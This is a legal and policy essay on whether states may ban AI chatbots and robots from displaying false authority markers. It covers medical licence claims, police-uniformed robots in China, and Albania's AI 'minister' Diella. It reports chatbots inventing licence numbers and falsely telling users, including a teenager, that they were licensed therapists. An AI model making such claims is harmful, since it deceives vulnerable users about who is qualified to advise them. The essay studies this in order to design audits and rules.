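In December 1967 Daniel Schacht wore parts of an Army uniform in an anti-war skit outside a military induction centre in Houston. Two performers shot a third, dressed as a Viet Cong fighter, with water pistols, then cried out that the victim was a pregnant woman. Schacht got six months in prison under § 702, which forbids wearing a military uniform without authority. Congress allowed actors to wear one only if the portrayal did not "tend to discredit" the armed forces.

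In *Schacht v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court reversed a protester's conviction for wearing an army uniform in an antiwar skit. It struck out the condition that actors could wear the uniform only if their portrayal did not tend to discredit the military, because this left them free to praise the war but not to oppose it. The justices also said that the general ban on unauthorised uniforms was valid. Legislators can therefore restrict who wears a uniform, but they cannot make an exception only for flattering portrayals. A law that let a robot wear police dress in a recruitment film but not in a satire would have the same defect.

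It is harder to decide what counts as a performance. The government wanted to limit the exception to places like theatres, where everyone knows the show is make-believe, but the majority held that a street skit qualified. Justice White, in a separate opinion, would have let a jury decide whether "an ordinary observer" would have thought the scene was fictitious or real.

White's test works well for robots. It distinguishes a robot in police colours on a film set, which is part of a fiction, from the same robot ordering shoppers out of a car park. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a user can go from a story to a sincere medical question in the same conversation. A sensible court would look at the particular exchange as well as the label on the character.

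The First Amendment may still protect a false claim when it is made through clothing or paint. Appeals courts have disagreed about people who wear medals they did not earn. In *United States v. Hamilton* (2012), the Fourth Circuit upheld federal bans on wearing military uniforms and medals without authority. In *United States v. Swisher* (2016), the Ninth Circuit struck down the ban on wearing unearned medals, because wearing one conveys much the same false message as claiming aloud to have earned it. A security firm could argue on the same grounds that the badge on its robot is speech, although the firm, unlike a man showing off a medal, uses the badge to make people obey.

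### When the state licenses talk

States have long required a licence to diagnose patients by video, even though the doctor is only talking. The Supreme Court has recently made such rules harder to defend.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required pregnancy centres to post, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that "professional speech" is a separate category with less protection. It went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only talk therapy, challenged the ban. The justices held, eight to one, that the law as applied to her discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. They sent the case back to the lower courts for more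 rigorous scrutiny.

Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that this reasoning threatened many licensing and malpractice rules, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now*. The majority partly answered the concern about licensing by distinguishing Colorado's law from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications for a profession without dictating a professional's point of view.

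The Third Circuit's *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026) tested that distinction five months later. Two specialists licensed in other states wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by telemedicine without getting a licence there. The appeals court agreed that their advice was speech and that the licensing law restricted it because of its content, which would ordinarily have meant strict scrutiny.

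The court concluded that strict scrutiny was inappropriate because medical licensing has such a long history. Henry VIII gave the Royal College of Physicians power to license London's doctors in 1518, when physicians observed and prescribed but left manual work to others. Most American states adopted licensing early, repealed it around the time of Andrew Jackson's presidency, and later restored it. By 1898 every state had a medical licensing law. The law before the court passed intermediate scrutiny because doctors licensed elsewhere faced only some paperwork and a fee of several hundred dollars.

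This helps states that want to stop chatbots from practising medicine, but only up to a point. No board will license a chatbot, so its developer can't comply by getting it a licence. But licensing laws have always shut out people who could never qualify. The Third Circuit cited a 1907 New York ruling that upheld the conviction of an unlicensed man who gave no drugs but claimed to diagnose a disease and prescribed a diet. The court also stressed that unlicensed people may still discuss medicine in public, as long as they don't diagnose or advise individual patients. Chatbots both discuss medicine in general and advise individual users, often in the same conversation.

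States have a weaker historical argument for restricting AI therapy. The majority in *Chiles* noted that the first state law to license counsellors dates only from 1976. In June 2026 a federal judge held that Washington, D.C., could not require the counsellor Elizabeth Brokamp to have a licence to offer talk therapy to clients there, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represented her. Brokamp had lost a similar case in New York in 2023, when an appeals court decided that the state's law depended on the purpose of counselling, not its content. Courts could disagree in the same way about the state bans on AI therapy.

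A rule about titles avoids most of this problem. A company that removes a false licence number can still offer all of its chatbot's advice. A bill that targets the advice itself, such as New York's S7263, could make the company withdraw that advice.

### Is a chatbot's output anyone's speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes, which the courts have not settled. The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell killed himself after using Character.AI. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that a chatbot had falsely told him it was a licensed psychotherapist.

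Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to video-game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected, but did not explain how they were alike. The judge was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

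The decision was preliminary and left the company free to make a better argument later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the company's approach "an interesting choice" because it relied on its users' right to receive content when it could have claimed its own right to publish. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE made the argument that the company had not, contending that developers make expressive decisions when they train and tune a model and that users add their own expression through what they type.

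The parties settled, so no higher court resolved the dispute. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that there was still no definitive guidance. By October, OpenAI was using the First Amendment as a defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the widow suing the company was contesting it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

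One argument against protecting AI output is that a language model puts words together by probability and means nothing by them. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, replies that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that denying it protection would be worse because the government could then decide what AI may say. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that some of what developers do is expressive, but that it is wrong to treat either everything or nothing as speech.

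Iorio's position fits authority markers best. The user who wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" in Emilie's description was creating a character, as a novelist does, and has a strong claim to protection. Other users have an interest in reading that fiction and joining in. The claim is weaker for the licence number, which no user seems to have written. And a user who sincerely asks whether a doctor is licensed gains nothing from a right to receive a false answer.

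For that reason, a ban on false licence claims doesn't depend on how courts classify chatbots. Even if their output is speech, the state may restrict it when it is deceptive. The classification matters much more for a ban on fictional doctors. Defenders of that ban would need a court to hold that interactive stories lose their protection when a machine writes half of the dialogue.

### Could a state require a notice?

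Businesses have less protection when a state makes them add facts to their advertising than when it forbids them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The notice had to be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. *Chiles* left this exception in place.

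"This system has no medical licence" seems to meet that test easily, but in *NIFLA* the Court struck down a very similar notice. California had required certain unlicensed pregnancy centres to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court objected that the state had shown only a hypothetical risk of deception, and that centres had to include the 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, whatever else the advertisements said.

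Legislators could avoid those mistakes by requiring the six-word notice only when a chatbot displays a medical title or claims to be qualified. The notice would then correct a misleading impression that the service itself had created. *Zauderer* might still not cover notices inside a conversation, because the case concerned advertising, and a chat with a fictional character is closer to the product than to an advertisement for it.

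### Three bans compared

A ban on false licence claims is the safest of the three. Kennedy wrote that the government may restrict false claims made to obtain money or "other valuable considerations", and under Breyer's approach, rules about checkable facts are easier to defend in settings where lies do harm. Both lines of reasoning clearly cover a company that charges for a medical chatbot. A free role-play service is less clear-cut, though Emilie's offer to book an assessment looks more like a business offering a service than a man boasting at a meeting.

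The ban should cover only claims that a reasonable user would take as real, such as a false answer to a sincere question. Penalties are riskier than court orders to stop, because Kennedy noted that even fraud and defamation can require a knowing or reckless falsehood, and a company may not know what its model has made up. A legislature could reserve damages and fines for companies that knew of the problem and did nothing.

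Truthful uses of a title are harder to ban. If the imaginary Oregon hospital called its supervised system an "AI RN", it could argue that the state was restricting speech that deceived nobody. Oregon's case for a flat ban is reasonable but weaker than Pennsylvania's case against an invented licence number.

A ban on chatbots playing doctors, even in fiction, would restrict speech by subject, whether or not anyone was deceived. It would stop a comic writer from having a chatbot play an incompetent surgeon. Kennedy assumed that even the Stolen Valor Act would not apply to a theatrical performance, and the three dissenters, who would have upheld the Act, also read it as excluding drama, satire and parody. A court applying strict scrutiny would have little reason to accept the broader ban, since a narrower rule against false answers to sincere questions is available.

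The livery ban is almost as legally safe as the first. It resembles the uniform law the Court called valid in *Schacht*, and it protects the public and the police from false claims of state authority. But "police livery" is harder to define than a licence number. Black-and-white paint alone might be decoration, and a protest group might parade a robot in a parody of a police uniform. The ban would be strongest if it covered only robots that patrol or direct the public, and only markings likely to make people think the police had sent those robots.

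### The European test

European human-rights law reaches similar results more directly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed aims, including public safety, the protection of health and the rights of others. Courts then ask whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim. Breyer also described his approach as one of proportionality. It weighs the harm a law does to speech against the law's purpose and asks whether a less restrictive law would work.

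European courts would therefore not presume a law invalid merely because it singled out medical titles. The European Court of Human Rights also generally gives states more latitude over commercial speech than over political speech. Bans on false licence claims and on copied police livery should be upheld without much difficulty. A ban on all fictional doctors would still be hard to justify, since Article 10 covers artistic expression and a state could protect patients without such a ban. The main practical difference from the United States is in the cases between these extremes, where a flat ban on a protected title such as "AI RN" would probably have a better chance of being upheld in Europe.

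## Should police forces and ministries be allowed to put their own insignia on machines?

The law should let police forces and ministries put their names, crests and numbers on their machines, and should probably require it when a machine watches people in public. The case for dressing a robot as an officer or calling a chatbot a minister is much weaker. The usual arguments against impersonation don't apply, because these machines really do work for the police or the government, but a cap or title can still mislead people about what the machine can do and who is responsible for it.

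### Robots in police caps

Hangzhou's robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in August 2026. Each weighs 98 kilograms and moves between set positions at its crossing. Cameras and radar detect riders without helmets, e-bikes with passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal. The robots politely warn offenders, answer questions about directions, parking and traffic rules, and have an emergency function that connects people with the local police.

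SUPCON, the developer, says nearly 50 of these robots work in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects almost 200 by the end of 2026. Other companies make them too. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes a humanoid from DEEP Robotics that warned pedestrians and gave traffic signals near a sports centre during the race.

Police markers on Chinese robots vary from city to city. A photograph in eWeek's *China Deploys ‘Robot Police’ to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge* (2026) shows a robot in Wuhu with a police uniform, a white cap and sunglasses. People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026) reports that a robot there called Xiao'an has an official number, JZ001.

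An official description, like a police cap, can suggest that a machine has powers. The Hangzhou government's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) calls the 15 robots a "traffic enforcement team", although they enforce nothing themselves. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) says that two lifelike robots near the city's Expo exhibition centre "serve as auxiliary police officers". But Popa points out that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not to equipment.

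Popa adds that Chinese cities present the robots as working alongside human officers. But Shenzhen Daily reports that in Shenzhen's Longgang district, the robot in standard police uniform works with no human traffic police on site, so a driver who wants to dispute a warning has nobody there to talk to.

### Did the uniform change how people ride?

SUPCON credits its Hangzhou robots with helping to make two offences rarer: riding without a helmet and driving over the stop line. It says monthly cases fell by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify this, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether the uniform had any effect, because the police did not compare robots with and without uniforms.

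Several things at these crossings could make a rider put on a helmet. The robot has cameras, corrects people aloud in front of strangers, and reports those who ignore three reminders. A human officer may also be a few metres away. EHangzhou describes a rush hour in which the deputy head of the local traffic squadron directed one side of a junction while a robot worked on the other. A camera and a loudspeaker on a pole might have achieved the same 40%.

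The timing makes the figure even harder to interpret. The squad started work during the May Day holiday, when tourists crowd the area around West Lake, so offences might have fallen afterwards without any robots. The robots were also a novelty. The Independent's *China deploys country's first robot police squad* (2026) reports that people gathered on streets and crosswalks to film them, so traffic was not normal. Hangzhou had also seen uniformed robots before May. *Hangzhou AI Traffic Robot Hits the Streets* (Chen, 2025) describes an earlier model, in a fluorescent green police uniform, that police had been testing at several junctions since October 2025.

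The robots had issued more than 25,000 warnings by late June, according to EHangzhou, and more than 170,000 by August, according to SUPCON. If both counts are right and measure the same thing, the robots gave nearly six times as many warnings after late June as before it, in slightly less time. They may have worked longer hours or become better at spotting offences. Either change could distort the 40% figure if the counts of offences also came from the robots.

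The claim covers two offences, while the robots watch for at least four. SUPCON's figures for passengers on e-bikes and pedestrians crossing on red may be just as good, but the company sells robots and has an obvious reason to publicise its best results.

Frequent reminders from the robots could well make people ride more safely, and SUPCON's stated aim of correcting people before bad behaviour becomes a habit is sensible. But there is no evidence that the robots need a police cap to achieve this. The two small robot-obedience experiments that used uniforms don't provide any, because they measured only what people said they would do.

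### A robot without a uniform, and robots for prisons

New York's police tried the K5, an armless robot that did not look like an officer, in the Times Square subway station. It had blue and white paint but no cap or jacket. Passengers could press a button to talk to a person. The New York Times reported in February 2024 that the trial had ended after a few months. The K5 could not use stairs, and human officers had accompanied it on its rounds.

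Those officers may have done more than the paint to make the robot seem official. They also gave passengers someone to complain to. The trial is therefore poor evidence on whether a marked robot can command respect on its own, but it shows that a police force can make a robot recognisable without dressing it as a person.

Singapore plans to have humanoid AI robots help with dangerous police tasks and prison work by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

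Insignia would be more useful on a police robot in a standoff than on a robot in a prison. When police send a robot towards an armed man in a flat, he needs to know that it belongs to the police and not to a rival gang, and a large crest would make that clear. A prisoner already knows who runs the prison. If a robot refuses to let him see a nurse, he needs to know whether an officer made that decision and which officer can reverse it. He couldn't learn either from a guard's uniform on the robot, and the uniform might persuade him that the refusal was final. Unlike a pedestrian in Hangzhou, he can't walk away and ask someone else.

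### Albania's minister without a ministry

A title can mislead people even when the proper authority grants it, as the case of Diella, Albania's AI "minister", shows. When Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment, he described Diella as a cabinet member "not present physically", according to CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella would oversee the awarding of government contracts.

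The legal arrangement was less novel than Diella's title. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition lawmakers protested by banging their desks and shouting over him until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports.

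Diella also addressed the lawmakers during Rama's speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* translates part of the speech as "They have called me unconstitutional, this has hurt me." The lawmakers had objected to what the president and the prime minister had done, but the speech presented their objection as an insult to a colleague. This is much easier to do when the software has a face and a minister's title.

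In February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha sued the Albanian government for using her face and voice to create the AI minister, according to Reuters' *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). The government denies misusing her likeness.

A more serious problem concerns the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella. IntelliNews, relying on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August that prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director over allegedly rigged tenders. None of the accused had been indicted, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. Still, the people who build and run a system can influence what it does, and giving the system a minister's title does not make them honest. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but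 by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

In October, the Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenge to the decrees. It held that no actual constitutional office-holder was involved, whatever terms the decrees used, in an announcement that Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full. The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges called Diella a program and a tool for processing procurement data. They reasoned that it is not a person, so the rules on who may become a minister and which other jobs a minister may hold don't apply to it. It also doesn't have a ministry, because it lacks the staff structure, property and legal responsibility of one.

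Rama won the case. The majority held that they had no power to review the decrees, partly because the decrees had not created an AI minister, despite the title. They did not decide that an AI system may be a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

Although the government supplied Diella's title, on the majority's reasoning it is closer to a false marker than to an accurate one, because no one holds the office that the word "minister" signals. The title was still in use in mid-November, when "Minister Diella" presented a reform of centralised public purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

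The Hangzhou robot's police cap is easier to defend, because it represents a real police force and the robot does some of that force's work. But Diella shows that a marker isn't necessarily accurate just because a public body applied it. Legislators also have to ask whether the office or power it signals exists.

### Why a public machine needs a mark

The best argument for official insignia is that people have a right to know whose machine is watching them. An unmarked Hangzhou robot might pass for a tourist guide or an advertisement, and someone who asked it the way to the lake would not know that a police camera was filming. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the law professor Frank Pasquale argues more generally that robots and AI systems must always indicate who made, controls and owns them.

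Marks also make it possible to complain. SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If one warning in 20 were wrong, which is about the worst that figure would suggest, 170,000 warnings would include 8,500 mistakes. Most would cause only brief embarrassment, but some riders might find their names in a police file because of a bad camera angle. Those riders need to be able to tell the police which robot was responsible, and "JZ001 at the east gate" is more useful than "the robot in the cap" when a city has 15 of them.

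People also need to recognise official directions quickly. A driver at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in the three seconds it might take to work out whether a signalling robot belongs to the police or to a private business. In a fire or a flood, people who hesitate to follow directions could die.

That argument is weaker for the Hangzhou robots than it looks, because their gestures repeat what the traffic lights already show, so a driver who ignores the robot and obeys the lights does the right thing. Recognition would matter much more if the lights failed, or if the police wanted to override them, for instance to let an ambulance through. There would be a strong case for putting conspicuous police markings on a robot that could handle those situations.

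But conspicuous markings don't have to include a uniform. Human officers need uniforms because they would otherwise look like everybody else. A 1.88-metre machine on wheels already stands out from people, but people need help telling it apart from other machines. Police forces have long solved this problem for cars by painting the word "police" on them.

### What a cap leads people to expect

People expect someone in police uniform to have powers and to use judgement about when to apply them. A Hangzhou officer can stop a rider, or can see that the rider is rushing a bleeding child to hospital and wave the bike through. The robot can only ask the rider to stop. Nothing in its published list of functions suggests that it can recognise such an emergency and make an exception, although its emergency function could connect the rider to someone who can.

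The mistake could be dangerous for someone in trouble. A woman being followed at night might see a police cap and run towards it, expecting protection. The Hangzhou robots stop work at 6 p.m., but one left in place after hours would still look like help from across the road. Even a working robot could offer her only a camera and a connection to the police.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) describes a related problem called dishonest anthropomorphism, in which designers use people's habit of responding to human features in ways that mislead them about the machine. For example, a robot might seem to look away while its sensors keep recording. A cap is not a human feature, but on a robot with a head and arms it encourages the same habit. A helmetless rider behind the Wuhu robot could reasonably think that an officer in sunglasses facing the other way hadn't noticed.

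Pasquale would also object to the most lifelike robots because *New Laws of Robotics* holds that machines should not counterfeit humanity. The Longgang robot comes close to doing that, since it passes for a human officer at a distance. It is less clear whether this matters. A driver who stops at a red light because of what looks like an officer is not harmed, and learns the truth on getting nearer. The harm comes later, if drivers start to wonder whether a real officer waving at them is a robot that can't stop them.

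The effect on responsibility is harder to assess, because insignia can make it either clearer or more obscure. A crest on a robot lets people know to hold the police responsible, which is useful when a company built the machine and a model generated its words. Suppose a driver asks the Hangzhou robot whether parking is legal on a side street, gets the wrong answer and receives a fine. The police markings strengthen the driver's claim that this was official advice. But if the city introduces the robot as an "officer", the police can more easily say that the robot made the mistake, as though it were an employee who could be retrained or dismissed. Diella's title carries the same risk, because it draws attention away from Rama, who, unlike Diella, can resign.

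A robot's powers may also change while its uniform stays the same. Elizabeth Joh, a specialist in police law, predicted in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that some police robots would eventually use lawful force against people, and called for rules on their design and use before that happened. If the Hangzhou police one day gave their robots the ability to hold a suspect, riders used to polite reminders would see the same black cap. The police would, however, have to update any written statement of what the robots may do.

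Finally, real robots in police dress could help impostors. People who have never seen a police robot are likely to question the first one they meet. After a year of obeying police robots on the way to work, they may not look closely at a similar one in a private car park, so police-like paint on private robots would become more effective. Differences between cities add to the danger, because a visitor who has seen a black cap in Hangzhou and a white one in Wuhu has no way of knowing that a robot in a blue cap is fake.

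This is still a prediction, and one could reply that criminals also dress up as human officers, yet nobody proposes to abolish police uniforms. That reply would succeed if a uniform were as useful on a robot as on a person. But nobody has shown that a robot's uniform adds anything to a clear police marking, so even a modest increase in the risk of fakes counts against it.

### Marking the owner without copying the officer

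A rule could require public bodies to identify their machines and forbid them to copy an officer's dress or title. For a police robot that directs traffic, it might look like this:

| Mark | What it tells people | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name and crest of the police force | Who sent the robot | Required |
| Large unit number and a contact number | Which robot to complain about, and to whom | Required |
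| "This robot reports offences. It cannot arrest you." | What it can do | Required |
| High-visibility colours and standard traffic signals | Where it is and what drivers should do | Allowed |
| Police cap, jacket or rank badge | That an officer is present | Forbidden unless tests show a need |
| "Officer" or another title of office | That someone holds the office | Forbidden |

Hangzhou would have to make only small changes. It could keep the reflective vest, because road workers and cyclists also wear them and aren't mistaken for police. It would have to remove the black cap and make the force's name and a number large enough to read from a bicycle. Wuhu would have to remove its robot's cap, uniform and sunglasses. The general design of New York's K5 was already close to the rule.

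The main weakness of this compromise is that a police crest is also an authority marker. Bickman's guard had a badge as well as a uniform, so we can't tell from his experiment which of them made people hand over a dime. A robot with a crest might influence people almost as much as one with a cap, including on matters outside police business. The compromise allows that influence because a mark that identifies the police will usually carry some of their authority, but it removes the suggestion that an officer is standing there. The sentence about arrest should also help, although nobody appears to have tested such a notice on a robot.

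A police force could object that text is useless at a distance. Drivers can't read the phone number or the sentence about powers from far away, but they don't need either while braking, and riders who stop close enough to argue with the robot can read both. Drivers rely on colour and gesture, and the police may be right that a cap helps with those. If drivers in a fair trial missed signals from a capless robot much more often than from one with a cap, the police should be allowed to use the cap for that job, because safety at a junction matters more than distinguishing owners from officers. That result would not justify a cap on a robot that answers tourists' questions.

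Impostors could copy a crest and a number as easily as a cap, but people could check the number if the police published a list of real ones. The rule would also make some fakes easier to spot, because any robot dressed as an officer would be either illegal or part of a known exception. At present, people who see such a robot have to guess whether it is a fake.

The rule is simpler for software, because nobody has to recognise it at speed. A ministry's chatbot should display the ministry's name and name the official responsible for it, but it does not need a title of its own. Albania could go back to calling Diella the e-Albania assistant, keep the state's seal on the documents the portal issues, and name Rama as the person in charge. Citizens would get the same documents, and the government would lose only the publicity of appointing an AI minister.

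## How could limits on authority markers be enforced?

Regulators could enforce a ban on false markers fairly well against large chatbot services and robots in public places, because they can find the operator, test the system and order changes. They would have much less success against foreign scammers and people who run downloaded models anonymously. In those cases, giving real officials a sign that is hard to copy may help more, although any such sign can fail.

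### Defining the forbidden marker

A rule should be clear enough that two inspectors who read the same transcript agree on whether it contains a violation. A ban on "sounding authoritative" would fail this test. A narrower rule could forbid an AI system from claiming, when a user sincerely asks, to hold a licence, office or official power that no authority has granted it. For robots, the rule could list protected badges, titles and colours.

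Lists are easy to apply, but impostors can see what they leave out. In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams impersonating certain senior officials. Those scams decreased, but scammers switched to people the order did not cover, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). The police issued a second order in January 2026 to protect the remaining office holders and anyone else they considered at high risk of impersonation.

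A regulator with a list of markers that AI systems may not display would need the power to add to it quickly. The regulator could also ban close imitations, but companies can't always predict what a court will consider close. One solution is to fine companies only for using listed markers and to respond to imitations first with an order to remove them.

### Testing chatbots undercover

Most false claims will go unreported, because a patient who believes a chatbot is licensed has no reason to complain. Inspectors therefore have to pose as users, as Pennsylvania's investigator did. The California Board of Psychology tells psychologists in *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* that its investigations may include reviewing websites, advertising and chatbots.

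A single false licence number proves a violation, but a single clean conversation proves almost nothing, since the same chatbot may answer differently the next time. To find out how often a role-play service's medical characters claim a licence, a regulator needs an audit. It might work like this:

1. Auditors choose characters at random, giving popular ones a greater chance of selection. A character with 45,500 interactions matters more than one nobody has opened.
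2. They open a new account for each conversation and use the public website or app. Pennsylvania's investigator signed up with a government email address, which could help a dishonest company recognise testers and treat them differently.
3. They describe a symptom, chat for a randomly chosen number of messages, and then ask whether the character really has a licence and what its number is.
4. Two people who don't know which service produced each transcript decide separately whether it contains a false claim.
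5. They count each conversation once, however many false claims it contains.

The final questions should be direct. In their specification for identity questions, Gausen and colleagues single out those that a chatbot can answer without further inference, such as "Are you an AI?" For credentials, auditors should ask "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" rather than "Where did you train?", which could prompt a story they would have to interpret.

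Auditors also have to test the service as the public sees it. Diep concludes from the neurosurgeon experiments that a model's behaviour without a persona is a poor guide to its behaviour with one. A regulator could therefore learn little about a character from a developer's tests of the plain model underneath it.

### Why 299 conversations?

Suppose the auditors hold 299 conversations and find no false claims. If the chatbot makes a false claim in a proportion *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99^299, or about 4.95%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. With 298 conversations the probability is slightly over 5%, so 299 is the smallest sample that meets this standard.

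In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the general method for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to the accepted chance of error, here 5%, and solve for *n*. The table applies this method to chatbots.

| To show that the true rate is below | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
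| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the auditors find one false claim, they need 473 conversations, with no further false claims, to show that the rate is below 1%.

Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm. The same caution applies here, because even a rate just below 1% can mean many false claims. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. If one in a hundred of them asked a character about its licence each month, a 1% rate would mean 2,000 false answers.

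The calculation also depends heavily on the answers being independent. Suppose the auditors save time by asking four questions in each of 75 conversations, which gives them 300 answers. A chatbot that has denied having a licence once will probably deny it again, and one that has invented a medical degree may go on to invent a number. Diep likewise says that the four answers in each neurosurgeon conversation "are not four independent replications". In the worst case, where all four answers always agree, the auditors have only 75 independent results, and a clean audit would show only that the rate is below about 3.9%.

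If auditors instead vary the prompts, writing ten versions of the licence question and using each 30 times, they learn a lot about those ten versions and little about any others. In the extreme case, each version either always or never triggers a false claim, and they have only ten independent results. Even if they picked the versions at random from real users' questions, up to 26% of the other versions could still trigger false claims.

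Auditors can avoid both problems by drawing a new question for each conversation from a large collection of real ones. They should also include some very long conversations, because a persona may behave differently after 200 messages than after five. They should repeat the audit whenever the company changes its model, since the result applies only to the version tested.

### Screening 18 million characters

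An audit estimates how common false claims are but doesn't find every character that makes them. To find them, a platform would need software that screens every character. If almost all of Character.AI's 18 million characters are harmless and the software wrongly flags 1% of those, it will flag about 180,000 harmless characters.

Suppose one character in a thousand, or 18,000 in total, makes false claims, and the software catches 95% of these characters. It would then flag about 197,000 characters, and only about 9% of those flags would be correct.

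A platform with millions of users could probably still afford to have people review every flagged character. At two minutes per character, this would take about 6,600 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. But if the platform deleted flagged characters automatically, it would remove about 180,000 harmless ones, including many obviously fictional doctors.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too low. Diep used a language model to judge whether answers acknowledged being an AI, and its judgments differed from a human's on 9 of 177 answers (about 5%). Judging whether a character makes a false claim is a different task, and not every disagreement is a false alarm. But if the software wrongly flagged 5% of harmless characters, it would flag about 900,000 of them.

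Software that reads only characters' descriptions would also miss claims the model invents during a conversation, like Emilie's licence number. The platform could instead check each reply before the user sees it. As long as no medical board licenses software, any chatbot that sincerely gives a medical licence number as its own is making a false claim. A filter could detect such claims much more accurately than it could detect "characters that seem like doctors", although it would still have to allow for fiction.

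### Who can prevent the claim?

Several parties contribute to what a chatbot tells a user. In the table, "platform" means a deployer that lets users write and share characters.

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to deny having a licence, even when it plays a doctor | Control every instruction that others add |
| Deployer that writes its own persona | Choose the title, write the instructions and filter replies | Retrain a model that it only rents |
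| Platform | Add instructions to every character, filter replies and remove characters | Read every character's description in advance without delaying publication |
| User who wrote the persona | Leave out the title | Stop the model from inventing a number |

On Character.AI, one company is both the developer and the platform, so most of this responsibility falls on it. Elsewhere the roles are often separate, and the main responsibility should fall on the deployer or platform, because it controls the last steps before a reply reaches the user and can act with little effort. In Diep's neurosurgeon test, one added sentence made models much more likely to acknowledge being an AI. A deployer could add a similar sentence about licences and use a filter to catch any remaining false claims.

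A deployer can also undo the developer's work, for instance by telling a model not to say that it is an AI, so it is unfair to blame the developer for every false claim. But if a small firm gives clear instructions and a rented model still produces false licence numbers, the firm has a good complaint against the developer. The developer should be liable if it knows of the fault and does not fix it.

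Legislators have divided responsibility between developers and deployers in different ways. California's AB 489 covers both, while New York's S7263 would exempt developers that only license their technology to others. According to the law firm AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, California's companion chatbot law bars operators from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The person who wrote the "Doctor of psychiatry" persona should rarely be liable, because inventing a fictional doctor is lawful and the author may not know what the model will tell strangers. But fraud laws already cover someone who writes a persona to defraud people.

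### Downloaded models and foreign operators

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot correct or withdraw that copy. If the person who downloaded it uses it only for themselves, a false claim to hold a professional licence deceives nobody else, and a regulator has little reason to get involved. If they put it on a public website, they become its deployer and should have a deployer's responsibilities.

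People who use open-weight models to break the law can be hard to find. Many people run these models through hosting companies, as Diep did with all 16 in the study, and a regulator could ask the host to identify or cut off a customer who breaks the law. But if someone runs a model on their own computer, the regulator has no host to ask. Before releasing a model, a developer could train it to deny having a licence, but a determined user could retrain it to remove that behaviour.

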